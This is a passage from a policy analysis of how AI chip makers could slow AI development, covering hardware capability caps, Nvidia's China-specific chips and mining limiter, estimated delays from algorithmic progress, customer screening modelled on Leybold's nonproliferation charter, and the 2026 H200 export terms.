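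A chip maker that postponed one large delivery would probably have the same problem as Anthropic, because the customer would continue its research on the chips it already had and make up much of the lost time later. A lasting limit on the computing power available for AI research would be harder to get around, and Lifland's group prefers such limits to rules that block a model once it reaches a certain level of ability. But a chip maker can't easily impose one, because the same chips can switch between research and serving customers within a day. The developer, or an inspector inside the company, can measure how much computing power goes to research much more easily.

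Lifland also thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need an agreement with Beijing. His group wants American developers to pause their research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If China refused, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. A chip maker could make both countries less tempted to break an agreement by limiting supplies to each, though it can't negotiate the agreement itself.

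## Limiting what a chip can do

A chip maker can't easily control whether a customer uses its chips for research, but it decides how fast the chips are before it sells them. A capability limit can therefore work without anyone watching the customer. Its effect depends on which part of the chip the maker slows, whether buyers can undo the limit, and whether they can make up for it with more chips or better software.

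### Where a maker can cap performance

The most durable way to slow a chip's arithmetic is to permanently disable some of its processing cores. Makers already do this because large chips usually have a few defects. They include spare cores in the design and cut off the faulty ones with tiny fuses in the silicon. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that the full design behind the H100 has 18,432 cores of one common type, while the products that use it have 16,896 or 14,592. A maker can cut off more cores than the defects require, and the buyer has no practical way to reconnect them.

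Lowering a chip's clock speed, the number of steps it takes per second, can be much less durable. In 2023, Nvidia released a slower gaming card for China, the RTX 4090 D. According to a company statement quoted by Burke and Benson, customers could "overclock" the card, or raise its clock speed themselves, as they could with Nvidia's other gaming cards.

A maker can also give a chip less memory or slower memory. Buyers can't easily undo this limit because an AI chip's memory sits in the same package as its processor. The limit mainly affects people who run finished models, which is called inference. To produce each word of an answer, the chip must read a large part of the model from memory but does fairly little arithmetic with each number it reads. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) therefore recommends judging a system's capacity for training by its computing speed and its capacity for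 inference by its memory bandwidth.

Slowing the links between chips hinders large training runs more than it hinders the use of finished models. A large training run divides its work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results, whereas a few chips are often enough to run a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a strict limit of this kind, in which chips would have fast links within a small group, or "pod", and very slow links to everything outside it. A large training run might then take 100 times as long, while users could still get answers from finished models. But a buyer may be able to add other network equipment, so the maker has to limit every route out of the pod.

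Makers can also limit a chip with software. Firmware is the small program stored on a card that starts it up, and a driver is the program on the customer's computer that operates the card. Either can slow down one kind of work and leave the rest alone, which fuses can't do. But the customer controls the machine and what runs on it, so software limits are easier to defeat than fuses. The maker can also remove a software limit with an update, which helps if the limit proves too strict but makes it easier for customers or governments to press for its removal.

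### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has slowed some of its own products without any law requiring it to. In early 2021, gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because cryptocurrency miners wanted them too. Miners earn digital coins by using computers to guess answers to mathematical puzzles, and the number of guesses per second is called the hash rate. Nvidia announced that the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect mining of Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency, and cut the hash rate by about half, while games would still run at full speed (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*).

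Nvidia said it wanted to get more cards to gamers, but it also had a commercial reason, because it launched a separate line of mining cards at the same time. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, an unrestricted RTX 3080 gaming card made 98 million guesses per second and used 224 watts, while the best of the new mining cards made 86 million and used 320 watts. Miners had little reason to choose the mining card unless it was very cheap or Nvidia slowed the gaming card down.

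Nvidia extended its limit on Ethereum mining to more graphics cards in May 2021. Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would have the limit and carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label. Cards already sold kept their full speed. The new cards also had firmware that did not work with older drivers, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* explains, so the limit no longer depended on the driver alone.

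The limit had a mixed record. In March 2021, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it from some RTX 3060 cards, but later restored it, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that, a year after the wider launch, the mining software company NiceHash said it had completely defeated the limit on some cards. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reported that Nvidia eventually dropped the limit from its drivers. By then it had little purpose, because Ethereum had stopped using mining in September 2022.

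Nobody can say with confidence how many cards the limit moved from miners to gamers. The Block noted that card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, but cryptocurrency prices were falling too, which would have reduced miners' demand anyway. Still, the limit held for about a year on many cards, even though miners could make money by breaking it. A determined government laboratory might have broken it sooner and would have had no reason to announce it.

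A similar limit would be much harder to apply to AI. Ethereum mining is a specific calculation that a driver can detect. Training a model to read medical scans and training one to pick out military targets involve the same kinds of multiplication, so a driver can't slow one without slowing the other. A driver might be able to detect a very large training run from the amount of data passing between chips, but that would not reveal what the model was for.

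### The slower chips for China

The table compares the chips Nvidia slowed down for Chinese customers with the originals, using the main data-centre version of each. Speed is in trillions of operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Speed | Link bandwidth | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (original) | 312 | 600 GB/s | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s |
| A800 (for China) | 312 | 400 GB/s | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s |
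| H100 (original) | 989 | 900 GB/s | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 (for China) | 989 | 400 GB/s | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 (for China) | 148 | 900 GB/s | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for processing performance and one for the bandwidth of its connections, so a maker could escape the rule by getting below either. Nvidia reduced the bandwidth and left the speed on AI work unchanged. It also made the H800 slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters a great deal in scientific simulation but very little in AI.

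The Chinese developer DeepSeek then showed how far a buyer can work around slow links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) describes how the company trained a leading model on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek gave each eight-chip server eight fast network cards to carry more of the traffic between servers. During training, it avoided splitting individual multiplications among chips, because that requires constant communication. It also had chips calculate one batch of results while sending another.

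DeepSeek adapted the model as well. The model contains 256 "experts", smaller networks that each handle part of the work, and every piece of text passes through eight of them. DeepSeek required those eight to be on no more than four servers, which reduced the traffic between servers. Even so, up to 20 of each chip's 132 processor groups, or about 15%, had to handle communication instead of calculation. Some of that would have been necessary on H100s too. Nvidia had cut the link speed by more than half, but DeepSeek probably lost a far smaller share of its computing power.

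Nvidia designed the H20 after the government stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict, in October 2023. It cut the chip's arithmetic speed to about a seventh of the H100's, but restored the fast links and added more and faster memory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that, as a result, the H20 can match the H100 at some kinds of inference.

Fast inference also speeds up part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, and Zhao and colleagues call the speed of producing those answers a critical bottleneck. Cutting a chip's arithmetic speed sevenfold can therefore slow a modern AI developer by much less than a factor of seven. The US government seems to have noticed this, because its April 2025 licence requirement covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link bandwidth.

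### Why designing up to a legal threshold is not voluntary restraint

The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Under the October 2023 rules, the lower tier of controls began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips above a certain density. The rules also covered chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their density was at least 3.2, and the H20's is about 2.9. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" with its new products for China.

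A company worried about how buyers might use its chips would be unlikely to choose a speed 1.3% below the threshold of 2,400, because a chip just under the threshold is about as dangerous as one just over it. The threshold matters to the seller because it determines which sales need a licence.

The slower chips also increased what Chinese customers could buy. After the government restricted the A100, Nvidia could no longer freely sell it in China. The company was trying to supply as much as the law allowed, and the A800 let it resume sales with a product that was nearly as good. Hetzner (2023), in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*, describes the A800 as a solution to the threatened loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

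This was not improper. The government had set the limits, and Huang said in December 2023 that Nvidia was working closely with it on products that complied.

The A800's main link ran at 400 GB/s, well below the threshold of 600, so Nvidia may have cut more than the rule required. However, the rule counted all of a chip's external connections, not only the main link, and Nvidia presented the chip as a way of complying. It probably left the extra margin out of caution or because the design was convenient to engineer.

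If Nvidia obtained a licence to sell China the H200 at full speed but still slowed the links between chips to make large training runs harder, that would be voluntary restraint, even if the resulting chip was similar to an H800.

### Export fighters that found no buyers

The American aircraft industry has also tried selling deliberately limited products. In 1977, President Jimmy Carter restricted arms exports and barred companies from developing advanced weapons solely for foreign buyers. In 1980, he made an exception for an export fighter called the FX. It was supposed to be better than the F-5, a cheap and simple fighter, but not as good as the F-16 that the US Air Force flew. Companies had to develop it with their own money.

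General Dynamics replaced the F-16's engine with the J79, a less powerful design from the 1950s, and called this version the F-16/79. Northrop rebuilt its F-5 around a single modern engine and eventually named it the F-20. But in 1981 the Reagan administration relaxed Carter's policy, and Pakistan, South Korea and Venezuela soon arranged to buy standard F-16s. Neither export fighter entered service. Northrop gave up on the F-20 in 1986 after spending more than $1 billion.

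The F-16/79 is the clearer example of a failed capability limit, because buyers could compare it with the same aircraft fitted with a better engine. The F-20 had other problems. Two of the three prototypes crashed, and Washington would not let Taiwan, a likely customer, buy it. Foreign air forces were also reluctant to depend on an aircraft that the US Air Force did not fly, because spare parts and upgrades might be hard to get. The F-20 eventually rivalled the F-16 in some respects and still found no buyers, so a product made only for export can fail even when it performs well.

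General Dynamics and Northrop designed their products to stay within a government limit, as Nvidia did later, and lost their market when the government raised it. Something similar happened with chips in 2025. Nvidia proposed the B30A, a reduced version of its newest generation, for China, but President Trump refused to allow it, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. He then approved the H200, a full-speed chip from the previous generation. The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, says the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A would have had. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it gives buyers about twice as much processing performance per dollar as the H20, so few customers who can get an H200 have a reason to buy an H20 for training.

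A limit on a chip's capability works only while buyers can't get the full version. A company acting alone can withhold the full version of its own chips, but a government can undermine the limit by approving sales of a competitor's.

### How much time a cap gains

A slower chip delays its user, but the delay shrinks as software improves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate of that improvement in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used the results of 38 tests to put 179 AI models on a single scale of ability. They measured how much ability rose with computing power within three families of models, where the methods stayed the same. They then attributed any further improvement in the best models over time to better algorithms. By their central estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year.

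Suppose a maker sells chips that are $k$ times slower than the originals, and the buyer can't get any more of them. After one year, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given model by a factor of 6, and after $T$ years by a factor of $6^T$. The buyer can train that model once $6^T = k$, so the delay is:

$$T = \frac{\ln k}{\ln 6}$$

Halving a chip's speed delays the buyer by ln 2 / ln 6, or 0.39 years (less than five months). The delay is even shorter if the buyer's stock of chips is also growing. If that stock's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, like the AI chip sales described earlier, the combined growth is 15-fold a year and the delay falls to ln 2 / ln 15, or 0.26 years (about three months).

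| Cut in speed | Example | Delay from better algorithms alone | Delay if the buyer's computing power also grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | A cut the size of Lite Hash Rate | 5 months | 3 months |
| 3.5 times | H200 compared with the B300 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 7 times | H20 compared with the H100 | 13 months | 9 months |
| 24 times | H20 compared with the B300 | 21 months | 14 months |
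| 100 times | Strict limits on links, for large training runs | 31 months | 20 months |

Del Sozzo and colleagues made the comparisons with the B300, Nvidia's fastest chip of 2025, using TPP to measure speed. The formula treats a chip's usefulness as proportional to its rated speed, which is roughly true for training but not for inference, as the H20 shows.

These delays are uncertain because nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress precisely. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. With no improvement, the delay would end only if the buyer got more chips. At 50-fold a year, halving a chip's speed would delay the buyer by about two months.

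A developer that is behind may also improve faster than one at the front. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, measured how much less computing power later models needed to match the abilities of earlier ones. It found that the requirement fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged, and expected a fall of about 20-fold the following year. At that rate, a sevenfold cut gains eight months rather than thirteen. This estimate is more relevant to a seller that wants to keep a rival behind, and the sixfold figure to one that wants to slow the leading developers.

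Statements from Anthropic also suggest that hardware matters less than outsiders assumed. The Chinese news article *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that people generally overestimated how much computing power the company used for training.

However, researchers need chips to discover better algorithms, so slower chips can also slow this improvement. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 and research computing to the power 0.45. If a developer has a seventh as much computing for research, its progress slows to 7^−0.45, or 42%, of the normal rate. Its algorithms then improve by a factor of 6^0.42, or about 2.1, each year instead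 of 6. Relying only on its own discoveries, it would need about 2.6 years to make up for the sevenfold cut, compared with 13 months in the table.

The longer figure would apply only to a developer that learned nothing from others, but Chinese companies can read published research and use distillation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) likewise assumes that investment in computing drives progress in algorithms. If that is right, a cap on every developer's chips would gain more time than a cap on one country's, because there would be fewer new discoveries to copy.

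The delay also depends on whether the maker raises the cap as its chips improve. Suppose it caps the chips it sells to one group of buyers at the speed of its current best chips, and never raises the cap. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips on 16-bit numbers has doubled about every 1.43 years. At that rate, the cap would not hold these buyers back at first, but after four years their chips would be about seven times slower than the best ones, which would put them about 13 months behind.

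### Making up for slow chips with more of them

All these delays are shorter if a buyer can get extra chips. If it buys $m$ times as many, the remaining cut is only $k/m$:

$$T = \frac{\ln(k/m)}{\ln 6}$$

A buyer whose chips are seven times slower faces a delay of about 13 months. Buying twice as many chips cuts the delay to about 8 months, and buying four times as many cuts it to less than 4 months. Buying seven times as many removes the delay, apart from the difficulty of getting so many chips to work together.

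A Chinese company that can buy only H20s would need about 6,700 of them to match the arithmetic speed of 1,000 H200s. Because the H20 provides half as much processing performance per dollar, the company would pay about twice as much for chips. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per H200, the total cost would rise from $30 million to about $60 million.

The company also needs more electricity. Nvidia rates the H200 at 700 watts and the H20 at 400, so the chips' power consumption rises from 0.7 megawatts to about 2.7. If they run all year and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power costs around $1.4 million a year, far less than the extra $30 million for chips. Power would matter more in a very large cluster. Matching 100,000 H200s would take almost 200 extra megawatts for the chips alone, and finding a site with that much spare power could take longer than buying the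 chips. The company would also need nearly seven times as many servers, cables and network switches.

A large company or a government can afford to double its spending on chips. If it can buy as many as it likes, a cap on chip speed mainly raises its costs. To delay such a buyer for long, the maker has to limit the number of chips it sells as well as their speed.

Replacing fast chips with slow ones also wastes production. The H20 uses the same processor design as the H200, so making 6,700 H20s takes about as much advanced silicon as making 6,700 H200s. Nvidia may be able to make some H20s from defective processors that it couldn't sell at full speed. Otherwise, when factories are at capacity, selling many deliberately slowed chips leaves fewer fast ones for a maker's other customers.

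### Legitimate users and rival suppliers

A limit on general arithmetic slows a hospital as much as a weapons laboratory. It may even do the hospital more harm, because the laboratory can ask its government for more money. A hospital that has a fixed budget and can buy only H20s gets about half as much computing for training as it would with H200s. A maker can reduce this harm by choosing the limit that best fits the use it is worried about:

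| Use the maker wants to slow | Most effective limit | Peaceful users who lose most |
|---|---|---|
| Training very large models | Slow links outside a small group of chips | Companies and universities that train large models |
| Running surveillance software on a large scale | Slow memory | Hospitals, shops and others that run finished models |
| Simulating nuclear weapons | Slow arithmetic on 64-bit numbers | Weather forecasters, engineers and physicists |

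Slow links between chips seem the best choice for a maker worried about an AI race, because they mainly hinder training on thousands of chips, which most customers never do. A hospital could still run a diagnostic model, and a small company could still adapt an existing one. But the police could still run surveillance software too. Slow memory would hinder the police, along with almost every peaceful user of AI, so refusing to supply the police would be a better remedy if the maker could identify them.

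Buyers who dislike a limit may go to another supplier. Reuters, citing several sources, reported in February 2024 that Nvidia's new chips for China were less powerful than similar ones from Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations says DeepSeek's researchers rated Huawei's later Ascend 910C at 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which is about four times the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's slowed H20. Yet Chinese companies kept buying the slowed chips, partly because Huawei was short of its own and the H20 had fast memory and ran the software developers already used.

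Nvidia's experience also suggests a limit to how far a maker can slow a product. After the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Huang said the company could not modify that generation of chips any further for China, according to Pakistan Today's *Nvidia rules out new Hopper chip for China amid U.S. export curbs*. China had provided $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the previous financial year, or 13% of the total, so the company had a strong reason to find another version if one could be both lawful and worth buying.

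The rival's best chip sets a rough limit on how much delay a cap can cause. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the B300's speed. If Chinese buyers could get as many as they wanted, no cap on the B300 could slow their computing by more than a factor of seven, a delay of about 13 months. While Huawei is short of chips, a deeper cut can still cause some extra delay, but it also sends Huawei more customers. The H200 is twice as fast as the Ascend 950 and has two-sevenths of the B300's speed, so it still gives Chinese buyers a reason to choose Nvidia while leaving them about eight months behind those with the B300.

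## Refusing or rationing customers

Slowing a chip affects everyone who buys it, whereas a seller that chooses its customers can supply a hospital and turn away a weapons laboratory. To tell them apart, the seller has to judge each order, mostly from information the buyer provides. It will sometimes supply a buyer it should have refused or turn away a legitimate one.

### Deciding on a sale, step by step

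The cheapest checks come first, so that staff can spend most of their time on doubtful orders.

1. Check the law. Staff work out whether the chip needs a licence for its destination and whether any party to the deal is on a government blacklist. The chip's specifications, the delivery address and the published lists are usually enough to settle this. Missing a licence requirement can lead to prosecution, while an unnecessary application costs only time.

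2. Find out who controls the buyer. Company registers and audited accounts should lead to named people, a listed company or a government. A firm founded last month has no accounts, but it can give the names of its investors and a bank reference. A seller that stops looking too early may supply a front company, and one that insists on years of accounts shuts out every honest start-up.

3. Compare the stated use with the order. A signed declaration is worth little by itself, because a dishonest buyer will sign one too. Quantity and electricity are harder to fake. At 700 watts each, 5,000 H200s need 3.5 megawatts before any cooling, so the buyer should be able to name a data centre with that much power to spare. A hospital group that orders 5,000 chips to read scans may well have another use, or another customer, in mind. If the seller accepts a vague answer, it learns nothing, but if it demands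 trade secrets, it will lose honest customers.

4. Look for warning signs. Albright (2002), in *Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System*, lists questions that Leybold, a German maker of vacuum equipment, required its staff to answer in the 1990s. Is there a middleman? Does the customer want unusual labels on the goods, or offer to pay unusually well? Does it refuse to explain the rest of a large project, or keep the seller's engineers out of parts of the plant? One such sign is a reason to ask another question and rarely a reason to refuse.

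5. Estimate the risk of resale. Distributors and neoclouds should be able to describe the customers they expect and how they screen them. A buyer that orders more than it can use is a worry, because chips fetch a higher price where nobody can buy them lawfully. American officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore, helped Chinese companies to get Nvidia's chips. A seller that is too trusting can seldom recover a diverted chip, while one that is too strict cuts off the small customers who depend on distributors.

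6. Pass doubtful cases to someone outside the sales department. Sales staff who earn commission have a reason to overlook problems. The reviewer can question the buyer again, ask government officials what they know, and set a date for a decision. If staff refer too many orders, honest buyers wait for months. If they refer too few, the reviewer never sees the dangerous ones.

7. Refuse the order, or supply less. The seller should refuse if a serious doubt remains after the buyer has had a chance to answer it. It should also record the request, so that staff recognise it if it comes back under another name. For smaller doubts, it can ration. An order for 5,000 chips can go out in ten batches of 500, with a check on where each batch is running before the next one leaves. A dishonest buyer then gets 500 chips instead of 5,000, and an honest one has to wait.

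How much doubt should lead to a refusal depends on what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the buyer would misuse the chips, $H$ the harm that a sale would then do, and $L$ the loss from refusing an honest buyer. Refusing is the better choice when $pH$ is greater than $(1-p)L$, or in other words when:

$$p > \frac{L}{L + H}$$

If misuse would be nine times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the seller should refuse once it thinks the probability of misuse is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should refuse only above 50%. A seller can't measure precisely how bad each mistake would be, but the difference between these thresholds shows why a doubt that would justify refusing a missile laboratory may not justify refusing an online shop.

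When there are other suppliers, refusing an honest buyer and selling to a dangerous one both do less harm, because either buyer could get chips elsewhere. This changes the threshold for refusing a sale only if one kind of buyer can replace the chips more easily than the other. Suppose a dangerous buyer, such as a laboratory with government backing, could replace 60% of a refused order, while an honest buyer, such as a hospital, could replace none of it. Refusing would then prevent only 40% of the harm, and the threshold would rise from a 10% chance of misuse to about 22%.

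Most buyers who show a warning sign will probably be innocent. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 orders come from buyers who would misuse the chips, and that the seller's checks flag 80% of those orders but also 5% of the honest ones. The checks then flag 16 dangerous orders and 49 honest ones, so about three quarters of the flagged orders are honest. Now suppose that a reviewer examines the flagged orders, clears 44 of the honest ones, and mistakenly clears two of the dangerous ones. The seller then refuses 19 orders, of which 14 are dangerous. In this example, review reduces the number of honest orders refused from 49 to five, but the seller fills six dangerous orders, four that the checks missed and two that the reviewer cleared.

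### How Leybold came to arm Iraq's centrifuge programme

Leybold made vacuum pumps, furnaces and electron-beam welders, which join metal parts very precisely. Many ordinary factories need this equipment, and so do plants that enrich uranium by using fast-spinning centrifuges to concentrate the form used in bombs. According to Albright, during the 1970s and 1980s Leybold supplied nuclear programmes in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa that were not under international safeguards.

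After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) linked two of Leybold's welders to Iraq's secret centrifuge programme. *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993) reports that Iraq used the smaller welder for research near Baghdad and intended the larger one for a centrifuge factory. The larger one was still in its packaging when the war began, because an embargo imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait had blocked delivery of some of its parts. Even a very late refusal can have an effect if the equipment is incomplete without the next delivery.

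It is unclear how much Leybold knew. Iraqi officials who visited the company in 1982 to ask about welders hid their real purpose. The inspectors at first thought the welders had special attachments for holding centrifuge parts, which would have revealed that purpose. Leybold said these were standard fittings for tubes, and the inspectors later considered this explanation "plausible". But Albright also cites an Iraqi report on negotiations in the mid-1980s, which indicates that Leybold officials knew Iraq wanted a foundry to make uranium metal for nuclear weapons. Iraq never bought the foundry. Leybold denied knowingly supplying a weapons programme, and American and German investigations led to no successful prosecutions.

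The company admitted that weak German laws and its employees' own attitudes had discouraged them from checking what customers wanted the equipment for. A company is partly responsible for not knowing how its products will be used if its staff have no reason to ask.

### What Leybold's charter required

Bunn's *Countering Nuclear Black Markets by Strengthening Nonproliferation Culture* describes the inspectors' discoveries as part of the shock that made Leybold change. But Albright dates the arrival of a new management team under Horst Heidsieck to October 1990, before the war. The company had already lost business in Japan and the United States because of years of bad publicity, so it had a commercial motive as well as a moral one. It fired some employees, including a very senior official, and opened an export control office in May 1991.

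In March 1992, Leybold's board published the Leybold Charter, which gave preventing the spread of nuclear weapons "clear-cut and unambiguous priority" over commercial interests. Leybold would refuse a lawful export if it knew, or had reason to believe, that the customer would use it to develop nuclear weapons or the missiles that carry them. The rule covered countries without nuclear weapons that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty or did not accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities, along with any that Leybold considered sensitive for other reasons. It also covered customers in Germany who might pass the goods on. If a concern remained after consulting the authorities, Leybold would not make the sale.

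The charter did not oblige Leybold to refuse countries that already had nuclear weapons, so it was a policy of denial rather than a general slowdown.

To apply these principles, Leybold required staff to complete a form at each stage of a sale, from the first price request to shipment, and many forms needed several signatures. The shipping department could not release any product, even to a German customer, unless the export control office had signed the last form. The system also covered spare parts worth more than 5,000 Deutschmarks, and parts of any value for more than 35 countries that the German government considered sensitive. By 1993, the office had handled about 3,500 cases.

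### What Leybold gave up, and whether it worked

In 1992, Leybold refused to sell Israel's Soreq Nuclear Research Center spare parts for about 100 pumps it had supplied over the previous 20 years. German law allowed the sale. Soreq's purchasing manager replied that no other company could supply compatible heating elements and that some of the pumps might stop for good. The letter suggests that the refusal had an effect, and it is useful evidence because it comes from outside Leybold, though a buyer has a reason to exaggerate. Many other refusals are hard to assess because nobody knows what the buyer did next.

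That summer, Leybold also refused to start up a furnace it had already sold to India's nuclear fuel complex at Hyderabad for civilian use. American officials had advised against the work, though they had no legal power over it. Leybold cited India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An Indian official accused the company of breaking its contract and warned that his government might stop doing business with it. Leybold paid a substantial penalty. It could have avoided much of this cost by checking the buyer before signing, and its experience is a good reason for chip makers to write a right to refuse into their contracts.

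Leybold said the policy cost it tens of millions of Deutschmarks in lost business, but that it expected to earn more than that elsewhere. Most of the evidence that the policy worked also comes from the company. In its best example, Leybold refused a request from India, then refused the same request from a trading company in Bangkok, and later refused one from a firm in Moscow. Bernhard Herkert, who ran the export control office, said in 1993 that this had happened "more than once".

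The example shows that Leybold's records could catch a buyer that came back under another name, but not how many such buyers Leybold missed or whether this one found the equipment elsewhere. Bunn explains that such programmes are hard to measure in general, because a company that records fewer suspicious orders may be receiving fewer, its staff may have stopped reporting them, or the buyers may have become better at hiding. Leybold's policy did last, however. Oerlikon, which later took over the company, issued its own version of the charter, and conference organisers invited Leybold's managers to explain the policy as a model for others.

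Bunn's other example is Toshiba. In the 1980s, one of its subsidiaries falsified export documents to sell the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. One American senator proposed banning all of Toshiba's products for five years, and the company then tightened its export checks. Like Leybold, Toshiba changed only after a scandal threatened its business. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of whether a profitable company would do the same without such a threat.

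A chip maker could copy Leybold's forms and signatures, but it would find it harder to judge customers. Leybold could look for nuclear research centres, which are few and mostly well known, and it could ask whether a country accepted IAEA inspection. No treaty obliges countries to open their AI laboratories to inspectors. Leybold complained that neither Germany nor the United States kept a central list of front companies and that much of what the two governments knew was secret. A chip maker that wants to check remote users would probably need more help from governments than Leybold got.

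### Facial recognition, drones and AI models

Other companies have refused customers with much less preparation.

| Case | Motive | Scope | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition, June 2020 | Fear of police abuse and of false matches, after the police killing of George Floyd | IBM stopped selling general-purpose systems; Amazon and Microsoft refused US police | Amazon's one-year pause became indefinite; Microsoft's was to last until Congress passed a law | Specialist companies went on supplying the police |
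| DJI drones, April 2022 | To keep its drones out of combat, while it reviewed its legal obligations | All business in Russia and Ukraine | Temporary, with no end date | Both armies kept getting the drones through other countries |
| Anthropic's AI models, September 2025 | Security risks, and help for Chinese competitors | Companies more than half owned from China or another excluded country, wherever they operate | No end date | Several hundred million dollars in lost revenue, by Anthropic's account; some Chinese developers got access through false accounts |

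The facial recognition companies gave up relatively little. Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police departments at the time, so it was giving up only future sales. Police forces could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs from the internet. A police force needs only one supplier, so three well-known companies could leave the market without depriving it of the technology. Their refusal probably affected public debate more than policing. However, Amazon made a useful distinction by continuing to supply groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims, which it could do because it knew who those customers were.

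DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, suspended official sales in both Russia and Ukraine during their war. This did little to keep its drones from either army, because shops all over the world stock them and a volunteer can carry several across a border in a car. Even if the suspension had worked, it could have hurt one side more than the other, since one army might depend more on small drones. A chip maker has a better chance than DJI of tracking its products, because AI chips cost far more and need a data centre to be of much use, but smugglers have still managed to move them.

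Anthropic has the most control over its product because it keeps its models on servers and can close an account at any time. Even so, in February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on its models' answers. It detected those accounts because it could see how customers use its service, which a company that sells chips outright can't do. Anthropic's motives were mixed, since the policy also denies its best models to competitors. The security argument may still be right, but outsiders should want better evidence for it than they would from a company with nothing to gain.

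Leybold's policy seems to have worked better than these three mainly because the company's products were hard to replace and it checked every shipment. Good intentions can't explain the difference, since all four cases had them.

### The terms on which Nvidia could sell the H200

When the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, it required much of the procedure described above. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule requires exporters to confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, or for anyone developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Those users may not rent the chips remotely either. The exporter must describe the security at the buyer's site and explain how the buyer screens its own customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster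 than the exporter has said.

The laboratory test is the strongest of these checks, because the tester has no stake in the sale and can measure the result. The conditions on use are weaker because they depend largely on what the Chinese buyer tells Nvidia. The Bureau promises to check the certifications, but it would have trouble observing what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

One condition goes further than an ordinary ban on resale. A buyer that rents out its chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence, unless the Bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing an open model it had trained on H200s, which would keep the model from hospitals and universities as well as foreign armies.

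The rule also rations sales by capping a chip's sales to China at half its US volume. The cap rises with American sales, so it sets no fixed limit on China's supply. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is close to Huang's argument for a shared platform, and it gives officials a reason to approve buyers as well as screen them.

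The US government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). All three run consumer services, but they also rent computing to other companies. In January 2025, the Pentagon had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies, which Tencent called a mistake. A seller following the procedure above would have to ask why one department approved a buyer that another had linked to China's armed forces.

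### The sales and the halt

Nvidia's H200 chips reached China slowly. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Beijing loosened its import block to let some chips in, but most had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. By early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s had piled up there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

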